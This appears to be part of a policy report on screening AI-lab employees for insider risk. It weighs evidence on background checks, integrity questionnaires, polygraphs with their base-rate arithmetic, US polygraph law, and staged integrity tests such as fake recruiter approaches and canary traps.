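An alternative to screening by nationality is to examine a person's ties and behaviour. ITAR, the US arms export rules, already allows some foreign companies that handle military technology to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with government agents or business links. Nationality alone does not bar an employee under this provision. A developer could ask everyone in a sensitive post the same questions, which would also cover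 an American-born engineer with an undisclosed investor in Beijing.

This approach can fail because a spy can hide contacts and an honest immigrant has many innocent ones. Regular visits to parents abroad, for example, would count as regular travel. It works only if the adjudicator looks for concealment, obligation and pressure instead of counting trips. Judging contacts and conduct still seems better for most posts, with export law deciding the few cases where the developer has no choice. For the few posts that allow someone to copy the model weights, a developer might reasonably turn down a candidate whose close relatives a hostile state could threaten, whatever the candidate's citizenship.

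### Do background checks predict misconduct?

The evidence that a clean record predicts honesty is thin. A 2005 study by Michelle Keeney and colleagues for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and found that about 30 per cent of the saboteurs had been arrested before. But Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that at least a quarter of young Americans, and perhaps as many as two fifths, had been arrested by the age of 23 for something more serious than a minor traffic offence. An arrest alone therefore did little to distinguish saboteurs from other people.

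Old offences are even less informative. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura, in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), followed people first arrested in New York State in 1980. After about eight years without another arrest, someone arrested for robbery at 18 was no more likely to be arrested than other people the same age. So a developer probably loses little useful information under California's seven-year limit on reporting convictions.

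Studies of employees with criminal records give mixed results. Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eric Strader (2018) found that US military recruits with serious criminal records were no more likely than others to leave for poor performance, and were promoted faster. But the military had reviewed these recruits individually before accepting them, so the result is better evidence for careful review than for ignoring records. Dylan Minor, Nicola Persico and Deborah Weiss (2018) found that call-centre workers with records stayed in their jobs longer, but that those in sales were more likely than colleagues without records to lose their jobs for misconduct.

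Credit checks look weaker. In a small sample, Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues (2012) found that employees with better credit scores tended to perform better at work, but the scores were unrelated to misconduct. Even if debt does not make people dishonest, someone recruiting insiders might still use it to pressure or tempt them, and none of these studies tested that.

No study has measured how well vetting identifies future spies, because spies are too rare and the people an agency rejects never get the access that would show whether the rejection was right. The most dependable benefit of vetting may be that it catches applicants who lie about things the company can check, such as by inventing a degree or hiding a second employer.

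Even a perfect check before hiring can't detect a decision that someone makes later. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure reviewed more than 120 insider cases in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). Only 6 per cent involved someone who had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access, while in 76 per cent the person decided to do so on their own after being hired. Google hired Linwei Ding three years before Rongshu offered him a job, so no check at the time of hiring could have found that offer.

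## Honesty questionnaires and what they predict

Employers use honesty questionnaires, or integrity tests, to estimate how likely an applicant is to misbehave, even if the applicant has a clean record. The polygraph industry developed the early ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and demand grew after the US Congress restricted employers' use of polygraphs in 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used the tests, mainly to hire shop assistants and other less-skilled staff.

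### Overt and personality-based tests

Overt tests include direct questions about dishonesty. OTA quotes one about whether taking small things home from work counts as stealing. According to Sackett in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, others are about how common theft is, how severely employers should punish it and how easy it would be to get away with. Some tests also ask applicants to admit past thefts. The idea is that people who steal tend to think everybody does it and that it is easy to excuse.

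The purpose of a personality-based test is hidden from the applicant, who might have to say whether they love taking risks or make their bed. The answers produce scores for traits such as dependability, hostility, thrill-seeking and trouble with authority. In practice, the two kinds of test measure much the same thing. *Integrity Testing and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, a book chapter, describes them as strongly related to each other and to a blend of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

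### Validity coefficients and their corrections

A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's test scores and the later behaviour the test is meant to predict. Zero means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for, which is 9 per cent for a coefficient of 0.30.

Researchers usually correct the raw coefficient upwards, for two reasons. The first is that their measures of behaviour are unreliable. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and this makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. To correct for this, they divide the raw coefficient *r* by the square root of the outcome's reliability, a measure of how consistent the ratings or records are.

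The second reason is that researchers often see only a narrow range of scores. If an employer hires only high scorers, nobody learns how the low scorers would have behaved. The standard correction replaces *r* with *Ur*/√(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)), where *U* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired.

The best-known figure for these tests, 0.41, includes both corrections. It comes from 23 studies that tested applicants and later compared their scores with supervisors' ratings of their work. The average raw coefficient was 0.25. The ratings had a reliability of only 0.52, so the first correction divides by √0.52, which gives 0.35. Correcting for range with a *U* of 1.23 then gives just over 0.41.

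Both steps depend on numbers that researchers must often borrow from other studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that psychologists had overcorrected for restricted range for decades. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores shrinks to 60 per cent, and a large correction is justified. But many studies test existing staff, whom the employer chose by some other method, such as an interview. Unless that method correlates strongly with the test or the employer was extremely selective, the spread barely shrinks, and the correction should be below about 10 per cent. Researchers had routinely applied the large correction to these studies too.

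### The reviews and their disagreement

OTA concluded in 1990 that the research did not clearly support or dismiss the claim that these tests predict dishonesty. The tests' correlations with absence, dismissal and similar outcomes ranged from 0.16 to 0.62, and nearly all were below 0.35. Most of the researchers worked for the companies that sold the tests. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) replied in *Integrity Testing* that OTA's paper might mislead businesses and state legislatures.

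In a much larger review, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 coefficients for a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. They reached a more favourable conclusion, that the tests usefully predicted both job performance and misconduct across many workplaces. They published the results in a journal the next year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*.

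Two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter rules for including studies and found weaker results, especially for job performance. The table gives corrected coefficients.

| Review | Evidence | Misconduct | Job performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues | 665 coefficients, 576,464 data points | 0.47 overall; 0.39 (overt) and 0.29 (personality-based) for applicants followed up with outside measures | 0.34 overall; 0.41 for applicants followed up |
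| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 104 studies, 134 separate samples | 0.32 overall; 0.15 against employee records | 0.15, or 0.18 with a correction for range |
| Sackett and colleagues | The two reviews above, combined | Not estimated | 0.31 |

Sackett and colleagues got their figure of 0.31 by averaging the estimates from two reviews, 0.44 from the older and 0.18 from the newer. They accepted the range corrections in both reviews, and had raised the older estimate from 0.41. Their general criticism of range corrections therefore does not explain why their figure for honesty questionnaires is lower than the older one.

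Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, who wrote the older review, objected strongly to the newer one. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), they said the newer review used only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), blamed the newer review's cautious conclusions on its limited scope but welcomed its finding that scores are related to misconduct.

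Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, with corrected coefficients of up to 0.80 in studies that checked the questionnaire against a polygraph.

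In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, two outside experts, Sackett and Schmitt (2012), then tried to find the cause of the disagreement. They compared only the studies that tested applicants, followed them up and did not rely on self-reports. They thought the exclusion rules, the corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not investigate further because neither review had published a full list of the results it used. A buyer should be wary of a vendor who quotes 0.41 without mentioning this unresolved disagreement.

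### Why coefficients differ so much

The coefficient depends most on how researchers learn about misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employee records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Ones and colleagues found a similar gap, 0.58 for employees' admissions and 0.32 for outside measures.

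Self-reports probably make the tests look more accurate than they are, because the same person supplies both the score and the outcome. Someone who is frank about being tempted to steal will also be frank about having stolen. The problem is worst when people answer both sets of questions at the same time, as they did in every study that Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones found for *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*. In those studies, students' and employees' scores correlated with admitted substance abuse at between 0.34 and 0.51.

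Records have the opposite weakness, since they miss thefts that nobody noticed. If uncaught thieves score like caught ones, the true relationship is stronger than the records suggest. But OTA pointed out that the people who do well on the test may also be the best at avoiding detection. The true relationship could then be weaker, which is the more worrying possibility for insider risk.

Results also depend on whom researchers test and when they measure misconduct. In the older review, overt tests had a coefficient of 0.39 for broad misconduct, by outside measures, when researchers tested applicants and tracked their later behaviour. When they tested existing staff and looked at misconduct from around the same time, the coefficient was 0.94. A questionnaire cannot plausibly predict behaviour that well. Perhaps employees who have already broken rules adopt attitudes that excuse doing so. A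 developer that tries out a questionnaire on its current staff could therefore greatly overestimate how well it predicts misconduct.

Studies by test publishers also report better results than studies by other researchers. For job performance, the newer review found 0.27 in the publishers' studies and 0.12 in the others. Ones and colleagues replied that this does not prove bias, because the two groups' studies may differ in other ways. Their own review had found practically no difference between published and unpublished results, but this is only partly reassuring because test publishers' researchers had also written much of the published work.

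### Faking and coaching

Applicants can easily guess the answer an employer wants to an overt question about theft. Sackett reports that people told to fake score substantially better on both kinds of test. Yet scores still predict behaviour among real applicants, who have a strong incentive to fake. Ones and colleagues inferred that any faking that occurs does not destroy the tests' value.

This argument is sound for ordinary hiring, where many applicants barely try to fake their answers or do it badly, but not for a planted candidate. An intelligence service could obtain a commercial test, work out the scoring by trial and error, and coach its agent. A few coached agents among thousands of applicants would barely change the average coefficient, so a good average doesn't show that the test would catch them.

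Conditional reasoning tests, a newer format, are harder to fake because their questions look like logic puzzles. In Sackett's example, test-takers choose an explanation for why American cars became more reliable over 15 years. One answer is that the carmakers had previously known less about building reliable cars. Another is that they had built bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts, and choosing it suggests a readiness to see hostile motives in others. Sackett notes that people can fake these tests too once they know what the questions are for.

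Honest people can also score badly because they answer truthfully. As OTA observed, confessing to an old theft is an honest act. Someone who stole at 17 and has since reformed must either lie or give the same damaging answer every time they are asked.

### What a coefficient means for hiring

Even a test with a low coefficient can noticeably reduce ordinary misconduct. Suppose that 20 in every 100 applicants would commit some recorded misconduct in their first year if hired, and that a developer hires the half with the better scores. If scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves, a coefficient of 0.15 would reduce the number to about 17 in every 100 people hired, and a coefficient of 0.32 would reduce it to about 13. With a coefficient of 0.15, about 77 of every 100 people rejected would have committed no recorded misconduct that year.

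OTA found five studies in which employers hired people regardless of their scores and later recorded who was caught stealing or doing something similar. The tests' publishers ran all five studies, in grocery, department and convenience stores.

| People hired | Caught, among all hired | Caught, among those who passed | Caught, among those who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,790 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
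| 801 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 527 | 6.3% | 2.9% | 7.9% |
| 479 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| 61 | 9.8% | 6.0% | 27.3% |

In the largest study, hiring only people who passed the questionnaire would have cut the rate of detected theft by more than half, although the raw correlation between questionnaire results and detected theft works out at only 0.08. But 59 per cent failed, and 97 per cent of those who failed were never caught stealing.

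Ones and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn away some honest people whatever method it uses, and that a valid test reduces the number of mistakes. That is a fair defence of using the tests in hiring, but it would not justify dismissing someone for a low score or treating the score as evidence of dishonesty, because few of the people who fail are offenders.

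The defence also assumes that the employer has enough applicants to be selective. Sackett calls the opportunity to be selective a scarce resource, since an employer who selects for honesty has less room to select for skill. A supermarket with two applicants for each till can reject half of them, but a developer with three qualified candidates for a post in chip security probably cannot. OTA also worried that someone misclassified by a consistent test would be misclassified every time they took it. If the few leading AI companies all used one questionnaire, an honest researcher who failed it could be shut out of the field.

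### From petty misconduct to espionage

The tests predict narrow outcomes much less accurately than broad ones. In studies that followed up applicants using outside measures, Ones and colleagues found that overt tests predicted broad misconduct at 0.39 but theft alone at only 0.13, even though most of the questions are about theft. Poor records of theft explain only part of the drop, since correcting for a reliability as low as 0.30 would raise the theft coefficient only to about 0.20. The researchers suspected that the tests measure general conscientiousness rather than a specific inclination to steal.

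Conscientiousness predicts espionage poorly. A spy who wants to keep their access has good reason to arrive on time, obey small rules and stay sober. Ana Montes was a highly regarded analyst while she passed secrets to Cuba. An engineer who leaks model weights out of conviction may sincerely believe that shoplifters deserve prison. Another who gives in to threats against a parent may have scored very well when hired. In these cases the betrayal depends on a cause or a threat that the questionnaire does not cover.

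The data also come from workplaces unlike AI developers. Of the 665 coefficients in the older review, 503 came from service industries, mostly retail. The outcomes included theft, lateness, absence, drug use and violence at work. For complex jobs, Ones and colleagues found a surprisingly high coefficient of 0.68 for misconduct, but it came from only 21 results covering 2,246 people, and they drew no firm conclusion from it. *Predictive validity of integrity tests for workplace deviance across industries and countries* (2023) covers 50 years of research, but its outcome is still workplace deviance.

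As with vetting, the missing study would be hard to run because spies are so rare. If one employee in 10,000 would commit espionage, a study as large as OTA's biggest would include, on average, 0.4 spies. Finding 50 would require studying half a million employees.

A developer could more realistically test whether a questionnaire predicts carelessness, such as sharing passwords or leaving confidential files open. Conscientiousness plausibly affects these lapses, and they happen often enough to measure. The developer would give new hires the questionnaire, keep the scores from their managers and compare them with recorded lapses a year later. With about 350 people, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Even a good result would justify using the questionnaire only to reduce carelessness, not to relax the two-person rule for anyone with a high score.

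## The polygraph and the arithmetic of rare offences

A polygraph records a person's bodily reactions while they answer questions. US intelligence agencies still use it to screen their own staff for spying. Its record matters even to developers that may not use it, because it illustrates a problem with any test for a rare offence: almost everyone who fails is innocent unless the test is extraordinarily accurate.

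### What the examiner compares

A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating, which it measures by how well the skin conducts electricity. None of these reactions is unique to lying. People also sweat because they fear that the examiner won't believe them, so the examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions.

The most common polygraph procedure is the comparison question test. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, the examiner first interviews the person and goes over the questions so that none is a surprise. Some questions are neutral, such as how old the person is. Relevant questions are about the matter under investigation. Comparison questions are about misdeeds that most people would rather deny, such as ever having stolen from an employer. In theory, liars react more strongly to the relevant questions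 and honest people to the comparison questions, so an honest person who finds the relevant questions more frightening will appear to be lying.

The concealed information test instead looks for signs that a person recognises a detail of the crime, such as which item a thief took, as *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* explains. The examiner names several items, and only someone who knows the answer should react more strongly to the right one. The test requires a known crime and a detail that has stayed secret, so it rarely suits routine screening.

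Screening is harder than questioning someone about a known event because the questions can be ambiguous. "Did you copy this file on Tuesday?" has a clear answer, but an engineer who once described a bug to their spouse may be unsure how to answer "Have you ever revealed confidential information?" Two people with the same history could sincerely give different answers. When testing applicants, the employer also has to predict future spying from something quite different, such as a lie about past drug use.

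### The 2003 review

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, paid particular attention to the screening of staff at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories. It found 57 studies good enough to use in estimating accuracy, all of which concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The laboratory studies among them covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers who had no training in beating the test and little to lose by failing it.

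In its review, the National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy on an index that runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect test. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in seven sets of field data. These figures are not percentages of correct verdicts, which also depend on how many people are lying and how suspicious a result must be before the examiner fails someone. At thresholds that failed about 10 per cent of truthful people, the tests caught between 43 and 100 per cent of liars, depending on the study.

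The reviewers thought that even these figures were too high for ordinary investigations. Field studies often treat a confession as proof of guilt, but examiners press for confessions mainly when the test result suggests deception. A guilty person who passes may never confess, and the study then leaves out the examiner's mistake.

There was much less evidence on screening. One simulation of the Energy Department's test produced an accuracy index of 0.90, but examiners could question truthful people who failed and remove them from the study if they found an innocent explanation. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its index was 0.81, but the questions were about matters such as convictions and bankruptcies, not espionage. In several simulations, examiners could not reliably tell which question a person had lied about. An examiner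 who pursues the wrong question may get a minor confession and miss something serious.

The reviewers imagined screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a test with an index of 0.90, higher than they thought real screening could achieve. The table gives their results for two thresholds.

| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
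| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, yet it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing the test at that threshold lowers the probability that a person is a spy only slightly, from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 9,959.

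Agencies appeared to favour lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people, or 3 per cent, had reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive in its counterintelligence tests. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that in October 2006 the department stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and staff unless it had a specific cause.

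### Research since 2003

Researchers still disagree about the polygraph's accuracy. Supporters claim 90 per cent or better, while critics consider the error rate unknown, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). The paper found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. They pooled 138 datasets and found an overall effect size of 0.69, with no sign that journals had published only the successes. They also argued that laboratory results apply outside the laboratory, though they acknowledged problems in the profession that make field tests less accurate. One affiliation listed on the paper is Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.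 The effect size is far higher than the coefficients for honesty questionnaires, but it mainly describes how well examiners detect lies about known events and does not show that they can predict theft.

In a small recent experiment, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, an examiner using a concealed information test correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. But the researchers had excluded five other examinations after the examiner noticed tricks such as deep breathing and finger movements, and two of those five participants were innocent. An employer could not simply leave such people out of a screening programme.

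### Admissions, deterrence and spies who passed

Agencies defend the polygraph partly by pointing to what people admit during it. A true confession is valuable even if only fear of the machine prompted it. Security officials told the National Research Council that the polygraph revealed far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. Some National Security Agency employees, for example, confessed during polygraph tests that they had used the agency's surveillance systems to spy on romantic partners.

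The benefit may therefore come from people's belief in the test. The National Research Council found no evidence that a working polygraph draws out more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real. It thought the test probably deters people for the same reason, but found strikingly little research on this. Confessions and deterrence would both decline if employees learned that the test often fails, and neither benefit justifies trusting somebody who passes.

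Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He later said his handlers had advised him to sleep well, relax and be pleasant to the examiner. Ana Montes passed one in 1994 while she was spying for Cuba. The FBI never tested Robert Hanssen while he was spying, but the National Research Council judged that three tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

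These cases show that passing a polygraph is no reason to relax other controls, though they do not establish how often spies pass. Keeping those controls matters most for trained agents, because a person can deliberately alter every reaction a polygraph measures.

### What American law allows

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. They also may not use the results of such a test or punish anyone for refusing one. The U.S. Code's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge honesty, so using software that claims to detect lies in video interviews could well be illegal too. A developer cannot avoid the ban with a waiver in its employment contracts. Employees and applicants can sue, and J. J. Keller's *Civil money penalties* (2026) gives a maximum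 penalty of $26,262 per violation.

An exception covers investigations of a specific loss, including the theft of trade secrets. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions*, the employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that employee of involvement, which access alone does not normally justify. The employer must explain its suspicion in writing at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. Google could probably have met these conditions for Linwei Ding after discovering his upload from China, but it could not have tested everyone on his team to see whether anybody else had taken files. Even when a test is lawful, an employer needs other evidence to dismiss someone over the result.

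The U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024) also lets the federal government test employees of defence contractors as part of its counterintelligence work. Government examiners could therefore test staff at an AI company with a defence contract, but the company could not run the tests itself. Stricter state laws still apply, according to the Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*. California, for instance, forbids private employers from making a polygraph test a condition of employment.

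Employers in some other countries have more freedom to use the polygraph. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes banks that test applicants and regularly screen employees in sensitive posts. A developer with foreign offices would need to check the law in each country, but the results are no more informative where the test is legal.

### From base rate to predictive value

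Three numbers determine what share of the people a test flags are guilty. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the group who have the property the test looks for. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those people whom the test flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of everyone else whom it clears.

The predictive value is the number of guilty people flagged divided by the number of all people flagged. As a share of the whole group, the guilty people flagged come to *bs*. The innocent people flagged come to (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), because 1 − *b* of the group are innocent and the test wrongly flags 1 − *c* of them. Therefore:

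Predictive value = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom are willing to steal, and its test flags 80 per cent of such people and clears 90 per cent of the honest ones. On average it flags 2.4 of the three, but it also flags 10 per cent of the other 2,997, or about 300 people. Only about 0.8 per cent of the people flagged are therefore willing to steal. The chance that the test misses at least one of the three is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³).

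A somewhat better test would not help much. If it caught 90 per cent of the would-be thieves, the predictive value would rise only to 0.9 per cent. A test that catches 80 per cent would have to clear about 99.92 per cent of honest staff for half of the people it flags to be real cases.

The developer would not know that three people were willing to steal, and could not find out from the test. If nobody were willing to steal, the test would still flag about 300 people. The difference between 300 and 302 is much smaller than the chance variation between rounds of testing.

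The polygraph is far more useful when there is already a reason to suspect someone. If other evidence suggests a 50 per cent chance that a suspect stole a file, failing a test with the same sensitivity and specificity raises that chance to 89 per cent. The legal exception for specific losses therefore lets private employers use the polygraph roughly where it works best, although one in nine suspects who failed would still be innocent.

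### Adding a second test

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the developer retested the 302 people with an equally accurate, independent test, it would flag about 1.9 of the 2.4 real cases and 30 of the 300 honest people, and the predictive value would rise to about 6 per cent. But the two tests together would miss 1.1 of the original three cases, compared with 0.6 for the first test alone.

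Two tests of the same person are rarely independent. An honest employee who panics in one polygraph test will probably panic in the next. Someone who is unusually frank in a questionnaire may be just as frank in an interview, while a trained agent may pass both. Knowing the first result can also influence the second examiner's verdict. The table's last row assumes that half of the honest people who fail once fail again.

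| Stage | People remaining | Willing to steal | Honest | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 3,000 | 3 | 2,997 | 0.1% (base rate) |
| Fail the first test | 302 | 2.4 | 300 | 0.8% |
| Fail both, with independent errors | 32 | 1.9 | 30 | 6% |
| Fail both, with shared errors | 152 | 1.9 | 150 | 1.3% |

If two tests tend to be wrong about the same people, the second adds little, even though it looks just as accurate on its own. A vendor that offers a package of tests should therefore show how often the same honest people fail more than one of them.

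### Using a weak test to direct further checks

Defenders of weak tests can reply that a flag can be used to choose whom to review, without being treated as proof of guilt. Suppose the security team has time for about 300 detailed reviews a year. If it reviewed the people flagged, it would examine on average 2.4 of the three people willing to steal, eight times the 0.3 it would examine by choosing staff at random.

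Something like this happened with Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. Routine polygraph tests in late 1995 suggested that he was lying about contacts with foreign intelligence. Investigators then found unexplained bank deposits that followed his foreign trips, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. The bank and travel records were much stronger evidence than the polygraph, but the tests gave investigators a reason to look at them.

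This use makes sense only if the further check is too expensive to run on everyone but affordable for the people flagged. If software can search every employee's file transfers cheaply, searching only those who failed a test misses the guilty people who passed. Such software also produces false alarms, for the same arithmetical reason.

The further check must also tell guilty people from innocent ones. A doctor can follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, but the National Research Council found no comparable second test for spies. An interviewer's impression is a poor substitute, since people can barely detect lies from nonverbal cues, according to the review *Lie Detection*. A search of records can find a past theft, but it can't show whether someone might be willing to steal next year, because that person's records may look exactly like an honest colleague's.

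Finally, the further check has to be very accurate. If investigators wrongly concluded that 1 per cent of the honest people flagged were disloyal, that would be about three people, more than the 2.4 real cases in the group. At 20 hours each, the 302 investigations would also take about 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work.

### The cost of false accusations

The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. Some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years, and an official commission described the effect on morale as "devastating". If an AI developer used a test that clears 90 per cent of honest people, and barred everyone who failed from sensitive work, it would lose about a tenth of its workforce for that work. Even if all of the 20 people who may copy the weights under RAND's ceiling were honest, the test would wrongly flag two of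 them on average, and those two might be very hard to replace.

The harm can extend to people who never fail the test. Candidates may avoid an employer that could mistakenly label them disloyal, and employees may stop admitting small errors if they expect the security team to treat these as signs of guilt. The evidence is mixed on whether truthful people in some groups fail more often than those in others. In one set of training examinations at a Defense Department polygraph school, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones, but a different sample from the same school showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

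The National Research Council recommended that agencies still using the polygraph treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. A developer could apply the same rule to any screening test it may lawfully use. It could share the names of flagged employees only with a small team, leave their pay and duties unchanged during the investigation, and delete the flag if investigators find no separate evidence of wrongdoing. If managers would treat employees differently as soon as they learned of a flag, the developer should not run the test.

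## Staged tests of employees' conduct

A staged integrity test lets an employer observe employees' conduct, which questionnaires and polygraphs estimate indirectly. The employee has to believe the situation is real, so the employer has to deceive them.

Police forces have run staged tests of their officers' conduct since the 1970s, and many companies now send fake phishing emails to thousands of employees at a time. Their experience is probably the best guide for an AI developer, though none of the people tested could copy a frontier model.

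### Four situations a developer could stage

| Situation | What the testers do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach by a recruiter | A fake consultancy offers an engineer $500 an hour, then asks about an unpublished training method | Declines and reports it | Agrees to describe the method |
| Request to bypass a rule | Someone posing as a senior colleague asks for a file transfer to be approved without the usual ticket | Refuses, or checks by another channel | Approves it |
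| Found device | A USB stick labelled "salaries" lies in a meeting room | Hands it to security | Plugs it into a work laptop |
| Colleague's suspicious act | A colleague who is helping the testers asks someone to scan their badge while they are away | Refuses and reports it | Scans the badge |

The last situation copies the favour that Linwei Ding asked of a colleague at Google.

Australia's law enforcement integrity commission (ACLEI) told a committee of the Parliament of Australia (2011) that a test should give its subject a clear choice to pass or fail. This is hardest to arrange with the fake recruiter, because real recruiters often write to AI researchers and an engineer who replies has done nothing wrong. The test begins only when the consultancy asks for something the engineer knows is confidential. The testers should stop as soon as the engineer agrees, before the engineer shares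 any secret, or the developer will have caused a leak itself. For the file transfer, they can use a harmless marker file, as in credentialed testing.

The four tests also measure different things. In 2016, Matthew Tischer and colleagues reported leaving 297 USB sticks around a university campus. People opened files on at least 45 per cent of them, and most of those who answered a survey said they were trying to find the owner. Plugging in a stick is careless but is weak evidence of dishonesty. Combining the four results into a single integrity score would hide this difference.

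RAND's SL3 measures include a mild form of staging, in which the security team mounts attacks to see whether employees report them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add random checks of workspaces and devices at the third of their levels, and "canary traps" at the fourth. In a canary trap, the developer gives people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Police have done something similar by planting false information in a database where a suspected leaker will see it. A canary trap needs no actors and can run for years, but it works only if the developer learns of the leaked version, so it would miss a leak to a rival that used the recipe secretly.

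### Results from New York, London and Australia

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) adopted staged tests after the Knapp Commission, an inquiry into police corruption in the early 1970s, got better results from undercover operations than from ordinary investigation. In some tests, an undercover officer handed a colleague a "found" wallet full of money. In others, undercover officers posed as suspects carrying a known amount of cash or drugs, and the testers checked whether all of it reached the evidence store.

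The NYPD ran 486 tests in 2002 and 54 people failed, or 11 per cent, according to *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that works on the governance of police and armed forces. Police in New South Wales, which modelled its programme on New York's, had carried out 90 operations by 1999. According to the Parliament of Australia committee, 37 per cent of these ended in a fail and 27 per cent in a pass, while 12 per cent were sent for further investigation and 24 per cent were inconclusive or abandoned. Prosecutors brought 51 criminal charges, just over half of them against police officers. London's Metropolitan Police began testing in 1998, but the committee's history includes no results for that force.

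The New South Wales police force tested people it already suspected, and they failed 58 per cent of the tests that had a clear result. This high failure rate mainly shows that the force's suspicions were well founded. It does not mean that most of the state's police were corrupt.

Random tests caught far fewer people, and some were poor tests of conduct. In a 1996 review of the NYPD's programme, summarised by DCAF, reviewers examined 40 random tests and found that officers did not appear to notice the bait in 15 of them. Some officers never left the patrol car. Officers were alone in only 18 per cent of random tests, compared with 67 per cent of targeted ones, and an officer with a witness has an extra reason to behave. The auditing firm KPMG concluded that year that the results of random testing did not justify its cost. The NYPD moved towards targeted tests but kept a smaller random programme.

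An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake of counting employees as having passed when they never noticed the bait. If a fake recruiter's message goes to a spam folder, an engineer who never sees it has not refused anything. Testers should record whether each person saw the bait and exclude those who did not from the results.

### Random or targeted

Targeted tests are mainly used to catch or clear a suspect, and random tests mainly to deter everyone else. Most witnesses before the Australian committee preferred targeted tests. The Australian Federal Police put the cost of its own dedicated testing unit at A$8 million, according to the Parliament of Australia report, and ACLEI's head saw no role for random tests, partly because they would damage trust. The committee also preferred targeted tests, though it thought random tests could be a significant deterrent and might be worth reconsidering.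 Parliament legislated for targeted tests the following year.

A developer that suspects an engineer of copying files can search that engineer's transfers, as Google eventually did with Ding's, whereas police who suspect an officer of taking bribes in the street may have no record to examine. A staged offer could also alert the suspect or spoil an FBI investigation. Targeted staging makes more sense when the engineer is suspected of leaking information in conversation, which would leave no record.

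The rest of the time, the developer could choose whom to test by their job. It might test everyone who can copy the weights, perhaps 20 people, twice a year, and a small random sample of other staff. Nobody in the first group would be chosen because of a rumour or a manager's dislike. The Australian committee noted that tests aimed at a high-risk group fall somewhere between random and targeted.

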